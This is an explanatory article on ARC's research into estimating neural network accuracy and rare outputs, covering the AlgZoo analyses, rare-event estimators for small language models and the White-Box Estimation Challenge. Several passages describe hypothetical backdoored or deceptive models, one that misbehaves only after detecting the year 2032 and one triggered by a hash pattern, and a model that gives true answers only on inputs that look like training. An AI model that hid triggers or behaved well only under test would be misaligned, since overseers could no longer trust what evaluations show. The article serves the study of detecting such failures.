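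The count looks slightly too high. In the four cases with one neuron, the ratio of the coefficients is r, p, s or q, which ARC had already compared with 1, so those 4 bits are counted twice. Only the signs of A and B matter at the output, not those of all four output weights, which removes another 2 bits and leaves 34. The correction hardly affects the conclusion, because the uncertainty in the bits of optimization is larger than 6 bits.

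Comparing the coefficients seems to have an even larger advantage over sampling. It takes a few dozen operations, and computing the coefficients precisely instead of rounding to 1 part in 2,048 gives the error rate almost exactly. Running the network once takes about 25 FLOPs, and in 13,000 runs you would expect to see one mistake, with a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none. At that point the standard error is as large as the error rate, and reducing it to a tenth of the error rate takes 1.3 million runs.

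### Lucky guesses

But someone who knows nothing about the network and guesses that it is always right is also off by only 1 in 13,000. In squared error, the guess is as good as those 13,000 runs, and it takes no compute. On a single network, error at equal compute can't distinguish this guess from the analysis above.

The problem also affects less accurate networks. The network with 432 weights is 95.3% accurate, and a guess of 95% would be about as close as an estimate from 5,000 runs.

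ARC's remedy is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, and to average the squared error over many noisy copies. Suppose the copies are 80% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best single guess for all copies is then 80%, which has a mean squared error of 0.01. Sampling does equally well with about 15 runs per copy. To save much more than 15 runs per copy compared with sampling, a method has to work out from each copy's weights how much the noise reduced its accuracy.

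The test can catch failures like that of Gabriel Wu's estimator for the largest of ten numbers, which was almost exact on the trained network but not on noisy copies of it.

Noisy copies are all variations on one network, and an estimator could predict the effects of noise well without capturing much of what training produced. ARC considers it better to average over networks trained from different random seeds, although this takes more compute. AlgZoo includes five more networks with the same design as the one with 432 weights. An explanation that depends on what neuron 4 does in one of them won't work for the others, so this version of the test also favours methods that a computer can apply without human help.

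### Too many cases

Each of the table's six rows is a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same neurons are above zero at every step, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. ARC was able to check all six one by one, a method it calls "brute force".

According to candle-mi, an open-source software library with code for AlgZoo's networks, the number of regions is at most 2 to the power of neurons times steps. This bound is 16 for the network with 10 weights, 4,096 for the one with 32, and 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, for the one with 432. The bounds are loose because no input produces most of the patterns. After the first number, only its sign matters, so there are two patterns regardless of the number of neurons. In the network with 32 weights, which has four neurons, the second number splits each of these patterns into at most 5, and the third splits each of those into at most 14, so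 there are at most 140 in total. The same reasoning lowers the bound for the largest network to about 6 × 10³².

Checking even a minute fraction of that many regions ruins an explanation's score on both measures. Each region checked adds surprise, and the bits of optimization can't exceed the 13,824 bits in the network's 432 weights (32 bits each). Each check also takes compute. One run of the network takes about 5,000 FLOPs, so 10,000 runs take about 50 million and measure the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. That budget is far too small to visit 10²⁰ regions, let alone 10³⁰. One could sample inputs to find the most common regions, as candle-mi's documentation suggests for larger networks, but inferring the accuracy from those regions would still be estimating it by sampling.

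The network with 32 weights is 98.5% accurate. ARC already considered pure brute force inadequate for a network this size, so it looked for approximate symmetries instead. If two parts of the calculation are nearly mirror images, one check can cover both, which saves FLOPs and bits. ARC produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute. When averaged over noisy copies of the network, these estimates roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure about surprise accounting, and says only that it thinks it more or less has a full understanding of the network. It learned enough to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

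Matching sampling came first, and ARC generally expects it to be the easier standard. The budgets for the largest network suggest why. An estimator may use 50 million FLOPs, enough to check millions of separate facts about the weights, and may still be off by 0.2 points. A full understanding is allowed at most 13,824 bits of surprise in total, including errors, and probably far fewer, since training is unlikely to have determined every bit of every weight. Neither standard implies the other, because surprise accounting ignores compute, but a short list of coincidences often leads to a quick calculation, as it did with ten weights.

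### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the network with 432 weights, ARC looked for neurons that do something recognisable. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a nearly isolated pair. Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, one step late, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats it. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Here is what the five do on a list that begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.7, −0.4, with their weights rounded to whole numbers:

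| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest number. In the last row, this gap is 1.2 − (−0.4) = 1.6. Neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves out the number read one step earlier, and neuron 1 leaves out the number read two steps earlier. In the last row that number is 1.2, so neuron 1 holds the gap between 0.7, the second-largest number on the list, and the latest number.

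These "leave-one-out" maxima are a sensible way to do the task, because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. ARC hand-built a 22-neuron network that computes all ten maxima and is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, though, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built version. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many neurons, so they don't separate neatly into pairs. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and they are less accurate for the more complicated neurons. ARC hasn't tracked how the errors build up over ten steps. It has no estimate of this network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and it would consider such an estimate for most of AlgZoo's larger networks a major research breakthrough.

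ARC therefore posed it as a public challenge: design a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does at equal compute.

### Attempts by readers

Two people described their progress in the comments on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that three quantities predict them well: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far (counted as 0 if negative), and how long ago the largest appeared. The fit explained 99.2% of the variance, or about 95% on some subsets of inputs. The commenter called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because they had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons or worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

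Keane analyzed the whole network. Removing almost any part of it hurt accuracy badly, so no large group of neurons was idle. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

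Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In a promising next step, Keane found that once the network has read a large number, the set of neurons above zero follows a fairly stable sequence. For each pair of positions of the two largest numbers, the remaining steps then reduce to a single grid of weights. There are 90 such pairs, far fewer than 10³².

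However, Keane's formulas include only the two largest numbers on the list. Keane also found that setting the other eight to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100%, so all of the network's mistakes depend on the numbers the formulas leave out. An estimate based on the simplified lists would be 100%, 4.7 points too high. Sampling gives an equally good estimate with about 20 runs.

The discussion ended without a competitive estimate. The summaries of ARC's later posts, as listed in November 2026, don't mention one. They describe work on random networks and random products.

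### What readable features are worth

ARC considers the features a warm-up. In its view, an explanation of a network's good performance is an estimate of that performance, so even a clear account of five neurons is incomplete if it yields no estimate. Christiano defends this standard in *Returning to ARC* by arguing that an explanation of why a model does well on its training data should also predict when it will do badly on other data. A model might do badly, for example, because it gives true answers only when its input looks like training. If an account can't estimate the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, there is little reason to trust it about unusual ones. Christiano also gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, so it would be unwise to value only full success.

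The other answer is that the features are already useful. ARC used them to design a more accurate network, which is hard to do by accident. They can also be used to make predictions. The running maximum in neurons 2 and 4 starts at 0 and can't go lower, and the commenter's fit for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 likewise treats a negative second-largest number as 0. Unless the rest of the network makes up for this, the network should do worse on lists with at most one positive number, where the second-largest is negative. This prediction doesn't require an accuracy estimate, and anyone can test it by running the network on such lists.

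Ten numbers have 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs, and 11 of those patterns have at most one positive number, so such lists make up about 1.1% of inputs. Even if the network failed on all of them, they would account for less than a quarter of its mistakes. Someone can use the features to find a plausible weakness, which is useful for improving the network or deciding what to test, but they would still have to run the network to learn how often it fails.

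## Estimating rare outputs of small language models

An estimate as accurate as one from 10,000 runs of AlgZoo's largest network can be off by about 0.2 percentage points. A failure on one input in a million lowers accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, so an explanation that leaves it out can still be as accurate as sampling. Loss recovered has the same problem, because removing whatever causes such a failure hardly changes the average loss.

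Rare failures matter when a model has many users. Liu, Didier and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). At that volume, a one-in-a-million output would appear about 2,500 times daily. A rare failure can also become common when the inputs change. Hilton imagines a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and misbehaves only if it finds them. It would almost never fail on today's documents but would fail constantly once 2032 arrived.

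"Low probability estimation" is ARC's term for estimating how often an output occurs when it is too rare to appear in any computationally feasible random sample. It requires specifying the output and the input distribution precisely beforehand.

### Guessing zero

Always answering zero can have a smaller squared error than sampling, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion output. If an output has a probability of one in a million and the compute budget allows 10,000 runs, the expected squared error is 10⁻¹⁰ for sampling and 10⁻¹² for the constant guess. Sampling needs a million runs to match the constant guess's error.

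About 99% of the time, the output doesn't appear in the 10,000 runs, so sampling estimates zero, the same as the constant guess. Otherwise the output usually appears once, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. Nearly all of sampling's squared error comes from the times it finds the output, and that is the only reason it has a higher error than the constant guess. Squared error also doesn't account for the upper bound that sampling provides when the output never appears. After 10,000 runs without the output, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 in 10,000, which a guess of zero can't establish.

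The guess scores very differently by code length, because a single occurrence of an event with a stated probability of zero takes infinitely many bits to encode. Suppose the output occurs 10 times in 10 million inputs. If the stated probability is 10⁻⁶, the ten occurrences take 19.9 bits each and all the other inputs together take 14.4, for a total of about 214 bits. If it is 10⁻⁹, the total is about 299 bits.

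The table compares several estimates of this probability. The last column gives the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate.

| Estimate (truth: 10⁻⁶) | Squared error | Extra bits over 10 million inputs | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹² | infinite | infinite |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 85 | 992 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 6.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
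| 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 97 | 1.4 |

Squared error barely distinguishes the first three estimates, and it penalises an estimate ten times too high far more than an estimate of zero. The other two measures both rule out an estimate of zero. For errors of a factor of ten, code length penalises the overestimate more, while the Itakura–Saito loss penalises the underestimate more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a family of losses with a setting α, which includes squared error (α = 0) and the Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2). For small probabilities, α = 1 gives the extra code length. Setting α = 1.5 penalises over- and underestimates by the same factor equally.

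A score that rewards accuracy in the tail should depend on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, as the Itakura–Saito loss does. A tenfold error then counts the same for a probability of 10⁻⁵ as for one of 10⁻⁹. The score should also cover many events of different rarity, so that no single guess does well on all of them. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the best constant guess is about 10⁻⁶, with an average Itakura–Saito loss of 2.4. An estimator that is always wrong by a factor of three, too high as often as too low, has an average loss of 0.67.

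Missing a failure that never occurs in the scoring data doesn't increase code length, and the same is true of surprise accounting. A two-part code can also leave out the cause of a failure that does occur. In the example with 10 million inputs, a stated probability of 10⁻⁶ already reduces the code length to 214 bits, so describing the trigger would shorten the total only if the description took fewer than 214 bits.

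### Four estimators

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several estimators on real but very small language models, which were transformers with one, two and four layers. Gabriel Wu also built the estimator for the largest of ten numbers. Given a text, each model scores all 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. A randomly chosen token stood in for the catastrophe, and the task was to estimate how often the model would output it.

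Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including one of hexadecimal characters and one of English words, all with independent tokens at different positions. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then tested the estimators on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, and in that many runs even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

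Two of the methods use importance sampling, which can need far fewer runs than plain sampling. Suppose a model outputs the target only when token A comes first and token B second, and each independently has a probability of one in a thousand, so the true probability is 10⁻⁶. If we instead draw A first half the time and, independently, B second half the time, a quarter of the inputs trigger the output. We weight each of these by its original probability divided by its new one, which is (0.001 / 0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the expected average over all runs is still 10⁻⁶. A hundred such runs give a standard error of about 17% of the true probability, and plain sampling needs about 33 million runs to match that.

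The hard part is finding the new distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's score, and makes the tokens that raise it more likely. It chooses the token at each position independently. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing tokens and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

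The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, record activations near the output, and extrapolate to cases that never came up. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works as follows:

1. It records the last layer's activations for n inputs and changes coordinates so that they are uncorrelated.
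2. It splits each list of activations into two parts: one along a single direction chosen for the target token, and everything else.
3. It combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations, and calculates how often the target would have the highest score.

With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of runs used to find the true probabilities. Sorting avoids the need to check them one at a time. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the change of coordinates only makes them uncorrelated.

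### A ranking that depends on the score

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. QLD came second, and the normal distribution and plain sampling did worst. They scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first replaced every estimate x with ax^c + b. They chose a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of other tokens.

This adjustment removes zeros and corrects any consistent bias. Plain sampling returns zero for almost every token, so after the adjustment it gives little more than a well-chosen constant. The comparison therefore shows how well a method's estimates track the true probabilities after a correction that requires knowing many of them, which someone worried about a real failure wouldn't.

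Parulekar and Liu repeated the test in July 2026 without the adjustment. They used a loss from their family with a small constant added, which makes the penalty for an estimate of zero large but finite. They also tested a new method, GA-AMLS, which starts with 2,000 sets of last-layer activations and keeps the 40% in which the target comes closest to having the highest score. It copies these to get back up to 2,000, moves the copies at random, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so a one-in-a-million event takes about 15 rounds.

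The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions when over- and underestimates count about equally. Lower is better.

| Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

Importance sampling now does worst, mainly because it often finds no input that triggers a very rare output, so its estimate is zero. ITGIS does better than MHIS with one layer and worse with four, which would make sense if combinations of tokens matter more in deeper models. If underestimates count more heavily (α = 2), QLD beats GA-AMLS on all three models, because QLD tends to overestimate.

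The reversal isn't entirely due to the scoring. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for QLD, which improved QLD's results. The exact losses for importance sampling depend on how large a penalty they chose for estimates of zero. The estimates of the true probabilities are also uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD.

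This comparison is also not at equal compute. GA-AMLS uses 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs per token as QLD and takes three to seven times as long as importance sampling. The compute reported for QLD excludes the runs that record the activations, since all target tokens share them. On this evidence, QLD is the most attractive method for getting rough estimates for many outputs, if some overestimation is acceptable.

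### Knowing where to look

Later work on larger models has mostly followed the importance-sampling approach. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a given request are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. To estimate the original model's probabilities, they alter its activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and reweight the answers. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

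*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to tests that models almost always pass. It concentrates on the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, and so measures error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to reach that precision at an error rate of 0.01%. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman (2026) reports that a random walk through complete answers improves on direct sampling by a factor of 10⁸.

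All these methods run the model. The altered distribution can count as an explanation, since it records which inputs or answers make the failure likely, but it doesn't have to account for why the model fails there. Even when the explanation is bad, the importance sampling estimate is right on average, as long as the altered distribution can still produce every relevant case. A poor choice of distribution only makes the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues use a model's activations to decide which half-written answers to continue more often, and they prove that their estimate is also unbiased, however badly the activations predict the outcome.

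An estimator that is right on average can still be wrong almost every time if its average depends on cases that rarely appear in the sample. Suppose a second trigger accounts for nine tenths of the failures, but the altered distribution almost never produces it. Nearly every estimate will then be ten times too low, and the error will not be detectable from the sample.

QLD uses the model's internal activations, but it doesn't meet ARC's standard for a mechanistic estimate either. It learns the distribution of activations from a sample and assumes that unexamined inputs resemble it, an assumption that Winer's rule forbids. It also uses only the last layer's activations, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce them. Hilton calls the split between black-box and white-box methods a little arbitrary, since the importance-sampling methods use gradients, which depend on the model's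 internals.

The language-model experiments show that plain sampling is easy to beat at estimating the probability of rare outputs. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that good advice exists. Gabriel Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), describes importance sampling as a generalisation of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. An explanation that can't beat such a search adds little for someone who only wants to know how often a failure occurs.

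Hilton continues to look inside models because some triggers are practically impossible to find by search. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a fast way to find an input with a given result. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 50 zeros, finding such an input takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, tries. Importance sampling doesn't help, because an input that gives 49 zeros is no closer to one that gives 50. An estimator that found the check inside the network could treat the hash as random and immediately estimate the probability of misbehavior as 2⁻⁵⁰.

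The model that starts misbehaving in 2032 is a less artificial case. It might detect any fake newspaper from 2032 because some detail, such as the president's name, is implausible. Hilton suggests randomising the details, so that at least a few of the fakes would pass as real to the model, even if nobody knows which. Suppose three neurons each check one detail and the model misbehaves when all three are active. An estimator that uses this structure can show that the failure is possible without finding a fake that triggers it. None of the methods tested on language models can do this yet.

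### Rare events without running the network

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that an estimator can work out rare-event probabilities from a network's weights alone, though only for random networks. They took networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The threshold's average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They estimated this probability by cumulant propagation up to third order and compared the result with plain sampling, using about the same compute for each, enough for 5,695 sampling runs.

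With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30%, compared with 100% for guessing zero (by definition) and about 1,000% for sampling. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs, or 1,100 times as much compute, to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

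This result is much harder to get by guessing than a good estimate of an average. Wu and colleagues used 205 random networks, grouped by the size of the true probability, and measured error relative to that size. An estimate of zero gets no credit under this measure, and guessing the same constant for every network can't fit probabilities that span several powers of ten.

But this kind of rare event is easy to estimate. A neuron's input in a wide random network is approximately Gaussian, so inputs above 3 lie in the tail of a distribution that the algorithm already approximates well. Hilton's team found that in trained language models, a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the scores described the tail badly. Failures caused by a hidden trigger are even harder to estimate, because they come from a separate mechanism that may be undetectable in ordinary activations.

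Wu and colleagues hope eventually to use such estimates for training. Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never occurs in the training data, but if an estimate assigns the failure a small probability, training can adjust the weights to reduce that probability before anyone has seen the failure. The estimator would have to keep working as the network learns.

### Bounds, averages and tails

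A compact proof that a network is at least 95.31% accurate shows that it fails at most 4.69% of the time on the distribution the proof covers, but all of those failures could be of one particular kind, however bad. A proof that no input in some region causes that failure is much stronger, because it holds however often each of those inputs occurs. An estimate of average accuracy also limits the total failure rate, if it is right, but it doesn't show how serious the failures are. An accuracy of 99.99% allows one failure in 10,000, which could be a typing error or a disaster.

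A tail estimate gives the probability of one specified failure, and it can also limit that probability on other input distributions. If a change in the inputs makes no input more than 1,000 times as likely, the failure can't become more than 1,000 times as likely either. A failure with a probability of one in a billion would then have a probability of at most one in a million. Testing 10,000 runs without seeing a failure gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, which the same change raises to 30%, too high to be useful.

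This argument holds only if the estimate is accurate, and unlike a proof, an estimate is not guaranteed to be. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to be combined with tests on real inputs, partly because GA-AMLS can count activations that no actual text would produce.

The choice of input distribution matters just as much. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Their prompts are strings of tokens randomly picked from another model's vocabulary. This allows comparison under identical conditions, but the estimated probabilities changed substantially depending on which model's vocabulary they used. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how often such long answers occur in actual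 use.

For the model that behaves normally until 2032, a distribution of only today's documents may contain no input that would trigger its failure. The probability of failure is then exactly zero, and the constant guess of zero is correct.

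## The White-Box Estimation Challenge and whether beating sampling shows understanding

Wide random networks are the clearest case so far in which an estimator has beaten sampling without ever running the network. In May 2026, ARC launched a public contest based on this case, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates each last-layer neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs. The program may use any method, including sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs.

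In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely. A contest that lasts a few months can't identify the best possible algorithm, but it can show which methods do well when many teams, most with no attachment to ARC's theory, compete for prize money.

### The rounds and the score

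The contest had three rounds. The figures are from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | FLOP budget per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

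In every round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. The reference answers come from running each network on about a billion random inputs, roughly 15,000 times as many.

The score for one network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the compute the program used and B is the budget. Lower is better, and the final score is the average over many networks. (On AIcrowd's original page the floor was 0.5, but the later rounds used 0.1.) If a program exceeds the budget or crashes, the grader replaces its answer with zeros and gives no discount for low compute.

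For plain sampling, doubling the number of runs halves the error and doubles the compute, so the score is the same with 6,500 runs as with 65,000. In Phase 1 that score was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to a participant who read it from the grader's reports. A method with a tenth of this score has a tenth of sampling's error at equal compute, provided it uses at least a tenth of the budget. If it uses less, the floor means it is scored as if it had used a tenth.

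AIcrowd originally scheduled the results for 1 October but kept Phase 2 open until 17 October. A participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The prizes depend on a private rerun, so the public scores that participants quote are provisional.

### Sampling ahead at 32 layers

In the warm-up, with eight layers, the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's cumulant propagation with learned corrections. This changed at 32 layers, where one Phase 1 team started with an analytic estimator that passes means and covariances through the layers and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, the team's write-up, reports graded scores of 6.62 × 10⁻⁶ for the estimator and 2.88 × 10⁻⁷ for the sampler.

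That comparison is weaker evidence about sampling than it seems. Plain sampling would have scored about ten times better than the analytic estimator, and the team's improvements to sampling account for the remaining factor of 2.2. The floor seems to explain most of the factor of ten. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, reports a comparison by another participant, jamesrahenry, that matches the methods on the compute they actually used. A basic analytic estimator uses about as much compute as 512 runs of a Phase 1 network, and its error was about the same as that of 512 plain samples (the median ratio was 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38). The contest scores the estimator as if it had used 6,500 runs. So the analytic method was about as accurate as sampling for the compute it used, but it couldn't use more compute to become more accurate,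 as sampling always can.

For a while the team had believed that its analytic estimator was beating sampling, because it had misread a table in the contest software. It took its own estimator's distance from a sampled reference to be the sampler's error. The write-up also warns about a problem that favors sampling. With the software's default settings, the large random sample used as the reference contains the small sample being scored, so the small sample looks more accurate than it is. Scoring an explanation against sampling therefore requires a reference that doesn't share errors with either one.

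According to the census, the best purely analytic entries with a published write-up scored no lower than about 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the best published samplers reached about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The organisers agree, with AIcrowd writing that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling.

Most entrants published nothing, though. One entrant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a write-up. After the last public rescoring, the top entry scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling and five times better than the best published method. As of 18 August, nobody had publicly explained how it worked.

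### How to sample better

Some improvements to sampling require no knowledge of the network. Antithetic pairing runs the network on each random input x and also on −x. Gaussian inputs are symmetric, so this doesn't bias the average. If a neuron in the first layer receives z from one input, it receives −z from the other, and its two outputs add up to |z|. Their average, |z|/2, has a variance of 0.091, compared with 0.170 for the average of two independent outputs. The advantage fades in later layers. Whitening then stretches the set of inputs slightly so that its covariances exactly match those of the Gaussian distribution.

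In the 23-fold team's tests, pairing reduced the error by a factor of 1.33 and whitening reduced it by a further factor of 2.1. Other participants measured much smaller gains. One found a factor of at most 1.05 for each, and another found 1.14 for pairing. The results probably differ partly because the participants started from different samplers, and a trick helps little if another has already removed the same variation.

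The next improvement uses one fact about the architecture. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every output. As skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, explains (many entrants published under usernames), this separates an input's length from its direction:

average output = average length of an input × average output over all directions at length 1.

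The average length of an input of 256 numbers is 15.98. This needs no sampling, which leaves only the directions to choose, and they don't have to be random. *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* describes an entry of this kind for readers who don't know the mathematics. Several teams independently arrived at the same grid of 66,048 directions. The grid has 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used in both directions. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees.

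The census reports a theorem by a participant called kaileh57 that this grid is close to the best possible for 32-layer random networks in the limit of infinite width. No other fixed grid of the same size or smaller, with non-negative weights on its points, can improve on it by more than about 0.02% on average. The grid's expected error is about a third lower than that of randomly chosen pairs. A much larger reduction from the same number of runs requires using information about the particular network. The top Phase 1 entry had an error about five times lower than the grid's, so it probably used the network's weights for more than running the network.

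The published entries used the weights in two main ways. A team called SOX made an analytic pass through the network, which takes little compute, to estimate the mean and spread of every neuron's input. If the mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, the neuron is almost always off and the program can skip it. If the mean is more than three standard deviations above zero, the neuron just passes on a weighted sum. The program then uses its samples on the neurons in between.

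The other way is a control variate. Suppose the analytic method gives a good estimate of some average in the middle of the network. The sampler measures the same average on its own inputs, and if its figure is too high, the sample is unrepresentative in a known direction. The program can then correct the final output:

corrected estimate = X − β(Y − E[Y]),

where X is the sampled output, Y is the sampled middle quantity, E[Y] is its analytic estimate and β is a suitable multiplier. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, the correction removes 0.9², or 81%, of the variance. In practice the gain was smaller, because the analytic estimates were themselves wrong. The census reports that a team called Puffi used an estimate of layer 9 in this way and reduced its final error by 17.6%, with an improvement on 34 of 50 networks.

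### Analytic methods ahead at 16 layers

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This cut L/n, the ratio of layers to neurons per layer, from 1/8 to 1/64. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of a Kth-order method grows like (L/n)^K, so the change would reduce a third-order method's error by a factor of 8³, or 512. Sampling gets no such benefit. The real gain may be smaller, since the formula predicts a factor of 64 for the second-order example supplied with the contest, but the scores that participants reported imply about 17.

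The ranking reversed, as expected. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order estimator that was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. By 504aldo's figures, it scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 200 times better than pure sampling at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The leader's score that day was about half of 504aldo's. 504aldo doesn't know how the top entries work, but suspects that they represent the network in an entirely different way.

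Some Phase 2 entrants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) uses a weighted average of an analytic estimate (0.75) and a paired and whitened sampling estimate (0.25), and reports a score 24.85% lower than its baseline. This is close to the theoretical prediction. If the two errors are unrelated and sampling's squared error is three times as large as the analytic estimate's, these weights are the best ones and reduce the squared error by 25%. But the combined estimate's score was 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, much worse than 504aldo's. When the analytic estimate's squared error is 200 times smaller than sampling's, the best weight for the sampling estimate is about 0.5%, and including it barely reduces the error.

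So ARC's forecast looks right for the shape of network in Phase 2 but, on the public evidence, wrong for the shape in Phase 1. The contest can't show which kind of method is better in general, because the organisers picked both shapes. Its results do support quite well ARC's earlier account that sampling gains the advantage as networks get deeper and cumulant propagation gains it as they get wider. In jamesrahenry's tests, the depth at which sampling caught up with a basic analytic estimator rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

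### Ways to game the score

A score based on compute depends on an accurate count of that compute. The contest uses a software library that adds up the operations a program performs. Both organisers warned from the start that a program could tamper with the library, for example by changing the counts in memory, and said that this would be cheating.

Bugs in the counter can also affect scores. According to the census, a participant called mliston found that the library counted the multiplications in one operation but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget of anyone who used that operation. mliston disclosed the bug and didn't select the affected entry for the final rerun, but the entry still ranked 11th on the public board. In Phase 1, programs could also compute outside the counter, with the time counted against their budget. AIcrowd banned this in Phase 2 and allowed at most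 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping.

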